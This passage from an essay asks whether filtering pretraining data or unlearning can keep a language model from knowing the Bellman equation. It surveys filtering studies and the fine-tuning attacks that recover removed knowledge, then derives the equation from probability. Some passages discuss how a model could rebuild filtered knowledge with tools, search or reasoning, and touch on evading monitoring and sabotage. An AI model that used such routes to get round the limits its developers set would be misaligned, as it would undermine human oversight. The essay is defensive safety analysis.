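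The hard case is target text that was never labelled, which an ordinary filter would also have missed. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. In one run they deliberately left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they erased the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The rest of the network had therefore learned about as much from the unlabelled text as a model would normally learn from 0.7% of it. With an ordinary filter, the model would have learned from all of it.

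The labelled text seems to start a process that reinforces itself. Once the reserved part has learned some Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes that part. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The team then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's imperfect topic labels. They compared their method with a weak filter, which deleted only biology articles, and a strict one, which also deleted medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general knowledge, their model had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model. Their method took about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same level of general knowledge. They expect their models to be able to use biology that appears in a prompt, just as filtered models can.

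*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) scales the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters, with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code.

### Training against the removed text

Filtering normally discards the documents it removes, but *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of them to push the model away from the subject. Like Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi chose medicine as the subject to be forgotten. They ranked documents by medical content and removed the top-ranked ones until these made up 20% of the tokens. During training, they added one step of *gradient ascent* after every 50 ordinary steps, using the most medical of the removed documents. An ordinary step adjusts the model's parameters to make a text easier to predict, and gradient ascent does the opposite. The ordinary training between these steps seems to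 preserve the model's other abilities.

To test the result, they fine-tuned the finished models on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. They counted the tokens each model needed before it predicted unseen PubMed articles as well as a model trained without filtering. At about 1 billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while the model with suppression needed 2.09 million. At 113 million parameters, suppression raised the requirement only threefold.

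These results call for some caution. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the model's pretraining data. Suppression also hurt the model's biology performance slightly more than filtering alone did. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning for much longer, the suppressed model ended up no worse at medical questions than a model trained with token filtering.

### Why filtering looks durable in one experiment and fragile in another

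In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering withstood fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, but in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens undid it. The experiments differ in what they measured, what they removed, how large the models were and how strong the attack was.

Shilov and colleagues, Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi also tested *representation misdirection* (RMU), an *unlearning* method, which changes an already trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. RMU pushes the model's internal response to unwanted text toward a random pattern. Each team attacked its RMU models in the same way as its filtered models, which makes RMU a useful comparison.

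| | O'Brien and colleagues | Shilov and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forget domain | Hazardous biology | Biology articles on Wikipedia | Medicine |
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 254 million | 1.03 billion |
| Measure of recovery | Accuracy on questions | Matching the unfiltered model's loss | Matching the unfiltered model's loss |
| Fine-tuning tokens, filtered model | Withstood up to 305 million | 85 million (weak filter) | 0.10 million |
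| Fine-tuning tokens, RMU | Not tested | 13 million | 0.15 million |

O'Brien and colleagues tested models on particular facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles. Much of that ability isn't medical knowledge. A model can lower its loss by learning how abstracts are laid out, how authors report statistics and which drug names are common. It could probably learn much of this from a few dozen articles, long before it could answer a medical exam question.

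The blocklist caught almost all of the hazardous biology because the topic is narrow. Medicine is so broad that plenty of it remains in news stories, school materials and biology articles after a developer deletes the most medical documents. On answers to medical questions, document filtering raised the loss of Glarou and Jaggi's largest model by 1.27, while token filtering raised it by 3.04, so the model with document filtering had less to relearn.

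Glarou and Jaggi tried to restore what had been removed with the fewest tokens, choosing the *learning rate* (how far each step moves the parameters) for each model accordingly. O'Brien and colleagues tried to make their attack strong, but they ran it for a fixed number of steps and did not look for the smallest amount of text that would work. The RMU results show how much this could matter. Undoing this unlearning method took 13 million tokens in Shilov and colleagues' experiment and 0.15 million in Glarou and Jaggi's, almost 90 times fewer. A single fine-tuning step in the Wikipedia experiment used 260,000 tokens of biology text, more than the entire attack that undid Glarou and Jaggi's filter.

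The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* were about 0.06% of the model's pretraining tokens, and Glarou and Jaggi's 0.10 million were about 0.0005%. As shares of pretraining, the two amounts differ about 100-fold instead of 3,000-fold. It isn't clear whether this is the fairer comparison, because the studies conflict on how resistance changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover.

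Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the opposite. They trained models on protein sequences instead of text and removed viral proteins from the training data. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, up to 3 billion parameters, and hardly affected performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, for no more than about $80 of computing time even with the largest model.

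Results conflict on whether filtering is more durable than unlearning. The unlearning method RMU failed much sooner than filtering in the Wikipedia experiment, and somewhat sooner than document filtering in Rathi and Radford's largest models. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, it lasted slightly longer than document filtering at every model size. Only comparisons within a single experiment are very informative.

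Filtering is also only relatively durable. Maiwald and colleagues infer from the *Deep Ignorance* result that fine-tuning on 305 million tokens is enough to recover the lost performance, and estimate that a single attack would cost about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this isn't much fine-tuning, but argue that obtaining suitable text may be the main obstacle. The hazardous-knowledge collections and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. Someone trying to restore textbook mathematics would not face that obstacle.

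### No one seems to have filtered out a mathematical method

The domains these studies targeted for removal were hazardous biology, weapons knowledge, medicine, a language, general biology and viral proteins. All of them have a distinctive vocabulary or, for proteins, distinctive sequences. I found no published experiment that removed a mathematical method, such as dynamic programming, from pretraining text.

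 There seems to be nothing closer than an experiment on arithmetic.

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, filtered mathematics out of a language model's training data to test whether the model would still discover the number zero. They rewrote most numbers in a large collection of English web pages as words, so that "100%" became "one hundred percent". They then deleted every document that still contained symbols such as "+" or "=", leaving dates and times alone. 45.1% of the documents remained. The resulting model, with 124 million parameters, was much worse at predicting arithmetic problems than a model trained on the unfiltered pages, so the filter had worked.

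The team then trained its models on arithmetic problems with almost no zeros, and none could solve problems that involved zero. The model pretrained on unfiltered pages failed too, so the filter can't explain the failure. When the team added 64 examples with zero to the 10,000 training problems, the model with filtered pretraining solved more than 60% of the problems that involved zero.

This filter removed notation but left ideas expressed in words. A recursion is harder to recognise than a plus sign because it has no single identifying symbol and can appear as an equation, a paragraph or a loop in a program.

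Two other kinds of experiment resemble filtering a method out of pretraining data. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) describes removing specific algorithms, but from models that had already learned them in pretraining. Vintage models are trained only on text from before a chosen date, so they lack any method invented later, unless newer text has leaked in.

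## What a filter for sequential decision theory would catch and miss

The experiments on biology and medicine suggest roughly how a filter for sequential decision theory would behave. A developer would first have to decide what to remove. The narrowest option, a *name filter*, removes text that contains the theory's usual terms. A *concept filter* removes text that contains the theory's ideas in any vocabulary, notation or programming language. A *closure filter* also removes text from which a reader could work out those ideas.

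Four invented passages, of kinds that a large web corpus is likely to contain, show how the filters differ:

- A page from a control engineering textbook, with "Optimal Control" at the top, explains how to bring a satellite to rest using the least fuel. It defines the "cost-to-go" as the fuel burned now plus the cost-to-go from the satellite's next position and speed, for whichever thrust makes the sum smallest.
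- A paper presents a faster program for aligning DNA sequences. It prints the Needleman–Wunsch recursion, mentions once that this is dynamic programming, and spends the rest of its length on memory use and results for human genes.
- A programming contest solution chooses which items to pack in a bag of limited size. For each item, its 20 lines of code compare packing it with leaving it out, keep the better total and store the answer in a table called "memo". The code has no comments.
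- An exercise in a probability textbook describes a game in which a player rolls a fair die up to three times, may stop after any roll, and wins the number on the last roll. It asks what the game is worth on average to someone who always stops at the right moment. The book prints no solution.

### Filtering by name

A name filter needs a list of terms, such as "Bellman equation", "Markov decision process", "optimal control", "dynamic programming" and "reinforcement learning". It would remove the control page because of its heading. Whether it removes the DNA paper depends on how many terms it requires. The paper would stay under the two-term rule that O'Brien and colleagues used for biology. A one-term rule would remove the paper and its gene results, along with every news story that mentions reinforcement learning in passing.

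What the filter catches also depends on how much text it judges at once. If it judges whole documents, it would remove the entire textbook because of the satellite page, including chapters on stability that involve no optimization. A filter that judges single pages would miss the satellite page if the page had no heading.

Name filtering would miss both the contest solution and the die exercise. Adding "memo" to the list would catch the contest solution, but also many office memos. The filtered training data would still contain examples of the method in packing problems, stock control and gene comparison. It would lack the general statement of the theory, the explanations of why these problems are alike, and most of the research literature on reinforcement learning.

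### Filtering by concept

A concept filter needs a classifier that can recognise the recursion. It could use the rule for counting the renamed layer, which requires a state, a choice, an immediate score and the value of what remains. The control page and the contest solution both have all four. In the contest solution, the state is the items not yet considered and the space left in the bag, and the stored answers are the value of what remains. In the DNA paper, only the recursion meets the rule, so a token-level filter could remove the equation and keep the gene results.

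The die exercise gives a state (the number showing and the rolls left), a choice and a score, but the student has to work out the value of the remaining rolls. The filter therefore keeps the exercise and removes the solutions manual, which states that value.

Many texts would be borderline. Programmers would call a program that counts the ways to climb a staircase in steps of one or two dynamic programming. It uses recursion and a memo table but involves no choice, so a strict reading of the rule would leave it in the training data. A developer would also have to decide whether to remove chess programs, route planners and spelling correctors, and then get a classifier to apply those decisions consistently to hundreds of billions of tokens of code.

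Labelling errors would badly weaken the filter. A few more of them were enough to weaken Rathi and Radford's medical filter, even though medicine has its own vocabulary. Their labelling method used features inside a language model that respond to medical text. It is unknown whether a model has features that respond to the recursion in engineering, genetics and uncommented code alike, but someone could check by running the method on passages like these four.

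### How much would slip through

Suppose 0.5% of a 500-billion-token corpus, or 2.5 billion tokens, is on topic, and the filter has 98% recall and 44% precision. Those are the rates of the biology blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*, which Shilov and colleagues cite as an example of how imprecise affordable filters are. The filter would catch 2.45 billion on-topic tokens and miss about 50 million. Because only 44% of the tokens it removes are on topic, it would remove 2.45 / 0.44, or about 5.6 billion tokens in all, which is 1.1% of the corpus.

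A 600-page textbook has perhaps 250,000 words, or 350,000 tokens, so the text the filter misses would fill about 140 textbooks. The filter would need a recall of 99.986% to miss only one textbook's worth.

The on-topic share and the precision are both guesses. The biology blocklist's precision was probably nearer 11% on ordinary web text. The table varies both guesses and keeps recall at 98%.

| On-topic share of corpus | On-topic text left | Removed at 11% precision | Removed at 44% precision | Removed at 90% precision |
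| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02% | 2 million tokens (6 textbooks) | 0.9 billion (0.2%) | 0.2 billion (0.04%) | 0.1 billion (0.02%) |
| 0.5% | 50 million tokens (140 textbooks) | 22 billion (4.5%) | 5.6 billion (1.1%) | 2.7 billion (0.5%) |
| 2% | 200 million tokens (570 textbooks) | 89 billion (18%) | 22 billion (4.5%) | 11 billion (2.2%) |

The 0.02% row corresponds to the rough estimate for scientific papers in Dolma that name the theory. Precision affects only how much off-topic text the developer loses. The amount of on-topic text left after filtering depends on recall and on how much there was to begin with.

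The columns are a little misleading, because a filter's precision falls as its subject gets rarer. In the 0.5% case with 44% precision, the filter wrongly removes about 0.6% of the off-topic text. With the same error rates on a corpus where only 0.02% of the text was on topic, it would remove about 3 billion harmless tokens to catch 98 million on-topic ones, a precision of 3%.

Assuming 98% recall is also optimistic. If half of the on-topic text never uses the theory's terms, and a name filter catches 98% of the other half, about 1.3 billion tokens would remain, roughly the length of 3,600 textbooks.

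How much a model would learn from the remainder is harder to say. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment with English and Spanish stories, the effect of an ordinary filter faded quickly once even a little Spanish got through. The 100,000 tokens that undid Glarou and Jaggi's document filter are a five-hundredth of the 50 million. But those tokens came from concentrated medical articles, while the remainder here would be scattered fragments, which may be less instructive than a textbook chapter if a filter fails to recognise them. However, the missed text would also include working code, which is a complete statement of the method for anyone who can read it.

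### Removing what implies the theory

Suppose the developer had a perfect concept filter. The die exercise would still be in the corpus, along with everything a student needs to solve it. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, gives a name to what the developer would have to remove next. The *forget closure* of a result is the result together with everything that leads to it. Yang lists five parts, which for the Bellman equation would look something like this:

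- direct statements, proofs and code, such as the equation itself and any program that solves it;
- paraphrases that keep the meaning, such as the control page's cost-to-go;
- lemmas and building blocks that entail the result, such as the principle that the remainder of a best plan must itself be a best plan;
- chains of reasoning that rebuild the result indirectly, such as a solved stopping game followed by a remark that the same method works for other games;
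- "same-answer sets", which are different formulations with equivalent outputs, such as the linear program (a type of optimization problem) whose solution is the same value function.

Yang proposes making a trained model forget a result and its closure, giving it permitted axioms and tools, and testing whether it can derive the result again. A proof assistant, which is a program that verifies proofs mechanically, or a hidden set of tests would be used to check the answer. One suggested target is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way of finding a word in a longer text. Yang reports no experiments. If a model passed the test, Yang would take it as evidence that models can discover things, but a developer who wanted the knowledge gone would take it as a failure.

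Both would require knowing where the closure ends, which Yang's definition leaves open. On a strict reading, a theorem's axioms count as "building blocks" because they entail it, so removing the building blocks would leave the model nothing to derive the theorem from.

### When the implied fact is about a family

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with simple facts. A model has learned that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. Making the model forget the first fact achieves little if it keeps the other two, because the first can be inferred from them. *Deep unlearning* of a fact means removing enough other facts that the given rules of inference no longer lead to it. Here, removing either of the other two would be enough, unless the first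 fact also follows from facts about siblings or in-laws.

The team invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships. They trained four language models on the facts, then tried four unlearning methods on 55 of them, one fact at a time. Forgetting one fact deeply, so that it could not be deduced from the facts that remained, could require forgetting more than ten. For more than half of the facts, the team's search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets of facts whose removal would be enough.

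The team scored each method on how much of such a set it removed and how many of the other facts it kept. Of the methods that removed at least 80% of a set, the best kept only 77% of the other facts. Facts about family were lost more often than biographical ones, presumably because they were closer to the target. Suppressing only the target fact was easy and did little damage, so a developer who tested only for that fact would think the method had worked.

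Other work on language models describes the same difficulty. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) treats forgetting as working backward from the target fact to find which supporting premises to remove.

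### Does the closure stop anywhere?

In the family experiment, each premise is one small fact that a model can lose without much harm. The Bellman equation follows from much more general premises. Once someone has defined states, actions and rewards, deriving the equation requires expected value, recursion and maximization.

Removing expected value from the training data would take out the core of statistics and insurance and much of physics, and would still leave the version of the equation without chance, which is enough for DNA alignment. Removing maximization would take out most of economics and engineering design. It would still leave the equation for a fixed policy, which neuroscientists use to model dopamine, and a model could get from there to the full equation with only the idea of picking the better of two options. Removing recursion would take out proof by induction and much of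 programming.

The strict closure therefore includes these three ideas, and nobody would want a scientific assistant that lacked them. A developer would have to choose to stop the filter earlier. The filter could reasonably remove the principle that the rest of a best plan is itself best, along with stopping problems, game trees and solved examples of working backward, and go no further. It would then remove the die exercise but probably keep another standard exercise, which asks how many coin tosses it takes on average to get the first head, although a common solution uses a recursion.

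| Passage | Name filter | Concept filter | Closure filter, stopped early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control textbook page | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it |
| DNA alignment paper | Depends on the number of terms required | Removes the recursion and can keep the gene results | Removes the recursion and can keep the gene results |
| Contest solution | Keeps it | Removes it if the classifier can read code | Removes it if the classifier can read code |
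| Die exercise | Keeps it | Keeps it | Removes it |

Each step from the name filter to the closure filter removes more ordinary mathematics from the training data, but the model still keeps the three ideas.

### If the model can look it up or work it out

A filter controls only what a model learns in training. Once deployed, the model may be able to search the web, read what a user pastes into a prompt, or work out the missing material itself. Researchers have debated whether this defeats the purpose of filtering, mostly in discussions of weapons.

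In 2025, Kyle O'Brien announced the *Deep Ignorance* results in a LessWrong thread, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. One reader replied that a model with no bomb-making knowledge might still help someone who asked for a compact device that releases a lot of energy in under a second. The reader suggested that general text might contain "shadows" of the removed knowledge, such as engineering principles and news reports that mention bombs, from which a model could easily rebuild it. The reader added that the model would rebuild it with the same abilities that make it useful elsewhere, so a developer could not prevent the rebuilding without removing those abilities. The renamed layer and the code layer are such shadows of sequential decision theory, and they contain more of the theory than a news report contains about how to build a bomb.

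The older post *Failures of throttling logical information* argues more abstractly that limiting an AI system's data about something doesn't guarantee that the system can't model it, because the system could make up for the missing data by thinking very hard. Its example is a system with enormous computing power that works out what its programmer is like from conversation. A theorem is an easier case, since deriving it takes no observations.

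In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained publicly why the company had decided not to rely on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that if a model lacks the knowledge, nobody has to worry about users tricking it into helping or thieves stealing it. But removing only directly relevant text had relatively small effects, and broader filtering had mixed results. Wei expected filtering to become less effective as models use tools to do their own research. Filtering enough to make a difference would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that models would be much less useful for science. Wei left room for filtering subjects with few beneficial uses, such as papers on how developers keep AI systems under control. Sequential decision theory would not qualify, because it is used in medicine, engineering and economics.

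In a discussion of the statement on the same forum, one commenter generalized Wei's argument, saying that even a perfectly filtered model could reach the dangerous knowledge through search, tools and reasoning. Preventing that, the commenter argued, would take either a model that chooses not to or a monitor that stops it, and a developer who had either would no longer need the filter. Another commenter doubted that perfect filtering was possible even in principle. A third pointed out that people had worked out every existing dangerous technology, so a sufficiently intelligent model presumably could too.

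One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers was unconvinced and asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several stages of filtering, and whether it had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. The researcher's team had found that replacing the removed documents with extra general biology text undid most of the damage to harmless knowledge. The researcher also suggested training one filtered model for the general public, then further training a copy on the removed text for use by registered specialists. Someone else noted that Anthropic had published more encouraging results in 2025.

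If a developer replaced the filtered text on sequential decision theory with the nearest harmless substitutes, the new text would cover probability, optimization and ordinary programming. This would give the model extra practice with the premises it needs to derive the theory.

By autumn 2026 O'Brien had become less confident in filtering, writing that it is not enough on its own for open-weight models, because an attacker can fine-tune them on the missing material or put it in the prompt. O'Brien thought aggressive filtering might work for a time but would not hold up as models improved. In 2025 O'Brien had thought fine-tuning attacks mattered less, since anyone with the relevant documents could read them. That view changed after O'Brien had AI agents run experiments around the clock, which helped a great deal even for someone who already knew how to code. One person in the thread reported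 moving from pessimism about filtering to optimism, but gave no reason there.

### Raising the cost

A filter can be useful without making the knowledge unreachable. *On excluding dangerous information from training* claims that leaving out certain information would reduce risks from near- and medium-term models, but does not claim a significant effect on superintelligence. Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown is the strongest figure in favor of filtering, but it concerns predicting medical text and is a poor guide to how hard a theorem is to derive.

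Filtering could also give a developer more to monitor, because a model that has to look up the Bellman equation sends a search request, and a model that has to derive it may write out some of the working. A commenter on Wei's statement observed that the case against filtering concerns what models can do with tools, so it doesn't necessarily apply to sabotage or evading monitoring, which depend on what a model can do unaided. Another commenter suspected that inventing something by written reasoning is disproportionately hard when the whole pattern is missing from what the model has learned. If so, a model without the theory might plan less well in the middle of another task, even if it could reconstruct the theory when asked.

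This argument is weak for the equation itself, which fits easily in a prompt, and stronger for the practical knowledge needed to use it. Someone who trains a neural network by reinforcement learning has to know how to make the system explore, what to do when learning becomes unstable, and which shortcuts fail on large problems. Researchers learned much of this by trial and error, and a model could not quickly derive it from probability and calculus. It would have to run experiments, which take time and computing power.

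Most of that know-how is in papers that use the words "reinforcement learning", so a name filter would find it easily. This filter, the crudest option, would remove the part of the subject that is probably hardest to reconstruct and miss mainly the short recursion that is easiest. The resulting model would be worse at helping with AI research, a loss Millidge already accepts in proposing to remove machine-learning papers.

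## Deriving it from probability

A name filter or a concept filter would leave the die exercise in the training data, and anyone who solves it has done most of the work of deriving the Bellman equation. The remaining steps use facts about averages found in any introduction to probability, plus one less obvious idea. Lagrange multipliers, a tool from optimization, also lead to the equation, but the derivation from probability is shorter.

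### Three rolls of a die

In that exercise, the player stops after one, two or three rolls of a fair die and wins the last number rolled. The player can't easily judge whether to keep a 4 on the first roll, because that depends on what they would do with the other two rolls. After the third roll the player has nothing left to decide, so it is easiest to start there and work back.

With one roll left, the player expects the average of the six faces, 3.5. With two left, the player keeps a 4, 5 or 6, since each is more than the 3.5 expected from rolling again, and rerolls a 1, 2 or 3. Half the time the player keeps a number that averages 5, and half the time the player rolls again for an average of 3.5, so two rolls are worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3.5, or 4.25. With all three left, the player keeps only a 5 or 6, since only those are more than 4.25. That happens a third of the time and gives 5.5 on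 average, so the whole game is worth 1/3 × 5.5 + 2/3 × 4.25, or about 4.67.

The complete rule is to keep a 5 or 6 on the first roll and a 4 or higher on the second. *4.1.4 problem 4*, a worked solution to an exercise in an introductory probability textbook, derives the same rule by calculating expected winnings from the last roll back to the first.

As with the 30-day commute, working backward saves effort. It requires comparing a face with a number 12 times, rather than evaluating all 4,096 possible rules for the game.

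Conroy, in *A Collection of Dice Problems*, poses the same game with any number of rolls. If v(n) is what the game is worth with n rolls left, the answer is one line:

v(n+1) = average over the six faces of max(face, v(n))

With five rolls left, for example, the expected payoff under optimal play is about 5.13, so a player with six rolls should accept only a 6 on the first. This reasoning already uses a Bellman equation, in which the state is the face showing and the number of rolls left.

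### From the die to any decision problem

Let V(s, n) be the best expected total reward from state s with n decisions left. Four steps turn this definition into a recursion.

The first step is to write the total reward as today's reward plus all the later ones. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so today's expected reward can be calculated separately from the rest. In the die game, every reward is zero until the player stops.

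The second step splits the rest into cases, one for each possible next state. By the *law of total expectation*, also called the tower property, an overall average equals the sum of the averages within each case, each weighted by the probability of that case, as in the earlier calculation 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3.5.

The third step uses the Markov property to discard the past, so that the expected later reward depends only on the next state. For a fixed policy, which always picks action a in state s, these three steps give:

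value of s with n left = r(s,a) + expected value of the next state with n−1 left

Russo (2023), in *Course Notes On Dynamic Optimization*, proves this in a few lines from the tower property. It has no maximum yet.

The fourth step brings in the choice. The decision-maker maximizes over the current action and over the policy that follows it. The recursion needs the second maximization to move inside the average, giving the average of the best later values. In general this move isn't valid. If the player with two rolls had to decide before the first one whether to use the second, the game would be worth 3.5 either way, which is the maximum of the averages. Deciding after seeing the first roll gives the average of the maximums, which is 4.25.

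The two sides are equal when the policy may respond to the state. The average is then a weighted sum with one term for each next state and a separate choice in each term, so improving one term never harms another. The policy that makes the best choice in each state therefore maximizes every term, and so maximizes the sum. The argument fails if a rule links the choices. For example, if the player could roll again on at most two of the six faces, two rolls would be worth only 4.17. With infinitely many states, the proof must also show that the best choices together form a legitimate policy, and *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) proves an "interchange lemma" of this kind. Russo avoids the difficulty by assuming finitely many states and actions.

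Choosing each action based on the current state can work much better than fixing a plan in advance. Bertsekas (2009) illustrates this with a two-game chess match in *Lecture Slides on Dynamic Programming*. Bold play wins 45% of games and loses the rest, while timid play draws 90% and loses the rest. Every plan fixed in advance loses the match more often than it wins. A player who starts boldly, then turns timid if ahead and stays bold if behind, wins the match 40.5% of the time and loses it about 30% of the time.

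Together the four steps give the Bellman equation for a limited number of decisions:

V(s, n) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + expected V(next state, n−1) ]

With no decisions left, V is zero, and the calculation proceeds from there.

### The principle of optimality and where it fails

Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, went in the other direction, starting from a principle and reading the equations off it. The *principle of optimality* is that, whatever the first state and the first decision, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must themselves be optimal for the state that results. In the die game, a best plan for three rolls must contain a best plan for the last two. (Strictly, this holds only for states the policy can actually reach, since a mistake in a state that never occurs costs nothing.)

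Whether the principle holds depends on the objective. Suppose a player tosses a coin. Heads pays 20 and ends the game. On tails, the player chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal chances. The player dislikes risk and scores a plan by its average payoff minus a twentieth of its variance.

After tails, the sure 4 scores 4 and the gamble scores 5 − 25/20, or 3.75, so the player should take the sure 4. Before the toss, the plan "take the sure 4 after tails" has an average of 12 and a variance of 64, for a score of 8.8. The plan "gamble after tails" has an average of 12.5 and a variance of 68.75, for a score of about 9.06. The best plan for the whole game is therefore to gamble after tails, even though the sure 4 scores higher once tails has come up. Working backward leads to the lower-scoring plan, taking the sure 4.

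The cause is the second step of the derivation. The overall average is a weighted average of the branch averages, but the overall variance also depends on how far apart those averages are. Gambling after tails raises the average on that branch and brings it closer to the 20 on the other branch. The player cannot take this smaller gap into account after the coin has landed.

Investors who balance average return against variance face the same problem. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) study it over many periods in *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem*. An investor can commit to the best initial plan and stick to it, or can work backward and accept a worse result. In their numerical example, the two approaches give the same result with one period, and the gap grows with the number of periods. They restore the principle by changing the state from the investor's wealth to the whole probability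 distribution of that wealth.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, identified the objectives that the backward calculation can optimize exactly over a fixed number of steps without discounting. Among objectives that vary continuously with the distribution of the total reward, only the average and the *exponential utility* qualify, apart from rescaled versions of them. The exponential utility is (1/λ) × log of the average of e^(λ × total), where a negative λ penalizes risk. It works because the exponential turns a sum into a product, so past rewards multiply the score of every option by the same factor and can't change which option is best.

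Their proof relies on two conditions. The first is that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not reverse a preference between them. The coin game violates this condition, since the player prefers the sure 4 to the gamble but reverses that preference when each is mixed half and half with a payment of 20. The second is that adding the same amount to every outcome must not reverse a preference. A gambler who only wants to finish with at least 100 violates this, because the sensible bet depends on the winnings so far. Adding the winnings so far to the state fixes many such cases, but Marthe and colleagues note that the resulting algorithms need much more computation.

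### Problems without a last day

Working backward starts from the last day, but a driver who commutes indefinitely has no last day, and the total reward might grow without limit. Discounting limits the total. If daily rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1−g), which is 10 when the discount factor g is 0.9. The state also doesn't need to include the number of days left, because the future is equally long from every day. Multiplying the expected next value by g turns the recursion into the driver's Bellman equation, which has V on both sides.

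An equation with the unknown on both sides might have no solution or several. To show that this equation has exactly one solution, we can treat the right-hand side as an *update* that takes any guess for V and returns a new one. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their expected next values also differ by at most d, and multiplying by g reduces this to g × d. Today's rewards are the same for both guesses and cancel out. Taking the maximum can't widen the gap, because if every option's score changes by at most g × d, so does the best score. Each update therefore shrinks the largest difference to at most g times its previous size, which makes the update a *contraction*.

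The update brings any two different guesses closer together but leaves a solution unchanged, so there can't be two different solutions. Banach's fixed-point theorem (1922) adds that a solution exists and that repeating the update from any starting guess converges to it, a method called *value iteration*. The solution is also the best value the driver can achieve, because n updates starting from zero give the best value over n days, and discounting makes everything after day n worth less and less as n grows.

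For the driver, start with a value of 0 in both states. The first update gives 0 with the light off and −2 with it on. The second gives −0.9 and −3, and the third gives about −1.8 and −3.8. The values eventually converge to −9.3 and −11.4. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) proves in two lines that after k updates the largest error is at most g^k times the starting error. The driver's average cost is never more than 3 a day, so the starting error is at most 3/(1−0.9), or 30. After 76 updates the error is at most 30 × 0.9^76, or about 0.01. The right policy appears far sooner, because from the second update onward stopping has the higher calculated value when the light is on.

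At a discount factor of 0.99, the same accuracy takes roughly 1,000 updates. That count doesn't depend on the number of states, but each update has to visit every state. Russo gives the example of a robot with 50 sensors, each rounded to ten levels, which has 10^50 states. A model that rederived the equation would still need ways to approximate V on problems of that size.

A chance of the game ending can replace the discount factor. The University of Warwick's *1999, STEP II, q14 solution* answers an exam question for school-leavers about a player who rolls a die for as long as they like but must stop on a 1, and scores the last number rolled. The solution calls the best expected score V. Rolling once more then gives:

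V = (1 + max(2,V) + max(3,V) + max(4,V) + max(5,V) + max(6,V)) / 6

Starting from 0, repeated updates give 3.5, 3.83 and 3.94, which approach 4, the only solution. This update is also a contraction, because each roll has at least a one-in-six chance of ending the game.

### When the state is hidden

Unlike the driver, who can see the warning light, many decision-makers can't see the state directly. Suppose the die is either fair or a trick die with a 6 on three of its faces, and the player thinks the two equally likely. After the player rolls a 6, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the trick die from 50% to 75%, because the trick die shows a 6 three times as often. The player can treat this probability, or *belief*, as part of the state. It contains everything the past rolls reveal about the die, so the Markov property holds again and the same derivation applies.

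*Generalized Object Search* (2023) gives this derivation for the general case, using the tower property and then dropping today's belief because tomorrow's already includes its information. The derivation is no harder than before, but the calculation is harder because a belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many states to update.

### Which steps need a new idea

| Step | What it uses | Judgement |
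| --- | --- | --- |
| Write the total as a sum | Averages add up | Routine |
| Split by the next state | Law of total expectation | Routine |
| Discard the past | Markov property | Routine, once someone has put everything relevant in the state |
| Move the maximum inside the average | Separate choices in separate states | A short argument that is easy to get wrong |
| Ask what every state is worth | Value as a function of the state | A new idea |
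| Remove the last day | Contraction and the fixed-point theorem | Routine for anyone who knows the theorem |
| Allow hidden states | Bayes' rule | Routine, once someone thinks of using the belief as the state |

Bellman contrasted dynamic programming with the "classical approach" of listing every sequence of decisions and picking the best. Approaching the problem as a "practical man", Bellman asked how much information is needed to carry out such a process, and answered that a rule for acting on the current state is enough. The abstract of Bellman (1954), *Some problem in the theory of dynamic programming*, describes the method as moving the problem "from the space of decisions to the space of functions". This move is not obvious, because it makes the problem look bigger. To choose an action in one situation, the solver has to work out the value of every situation that might follow.

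The die game requires only a small step beyond probability. To decide whether to keep a 4, a player has to work out what the remaining rolls are worth, which is a single number. People solved stopping problems this way before the theory had a name. The driver's problem requires a larger step because the value of the future depends on the state, so the unknown in the equation is a function. But ordinary programs in the training data use a similar method. For example, the program that gives change in the fewest coins first solves every smaller amount. The idea would be hard to pick up by analogy only if the filter removed such programs as well as the stopping games.

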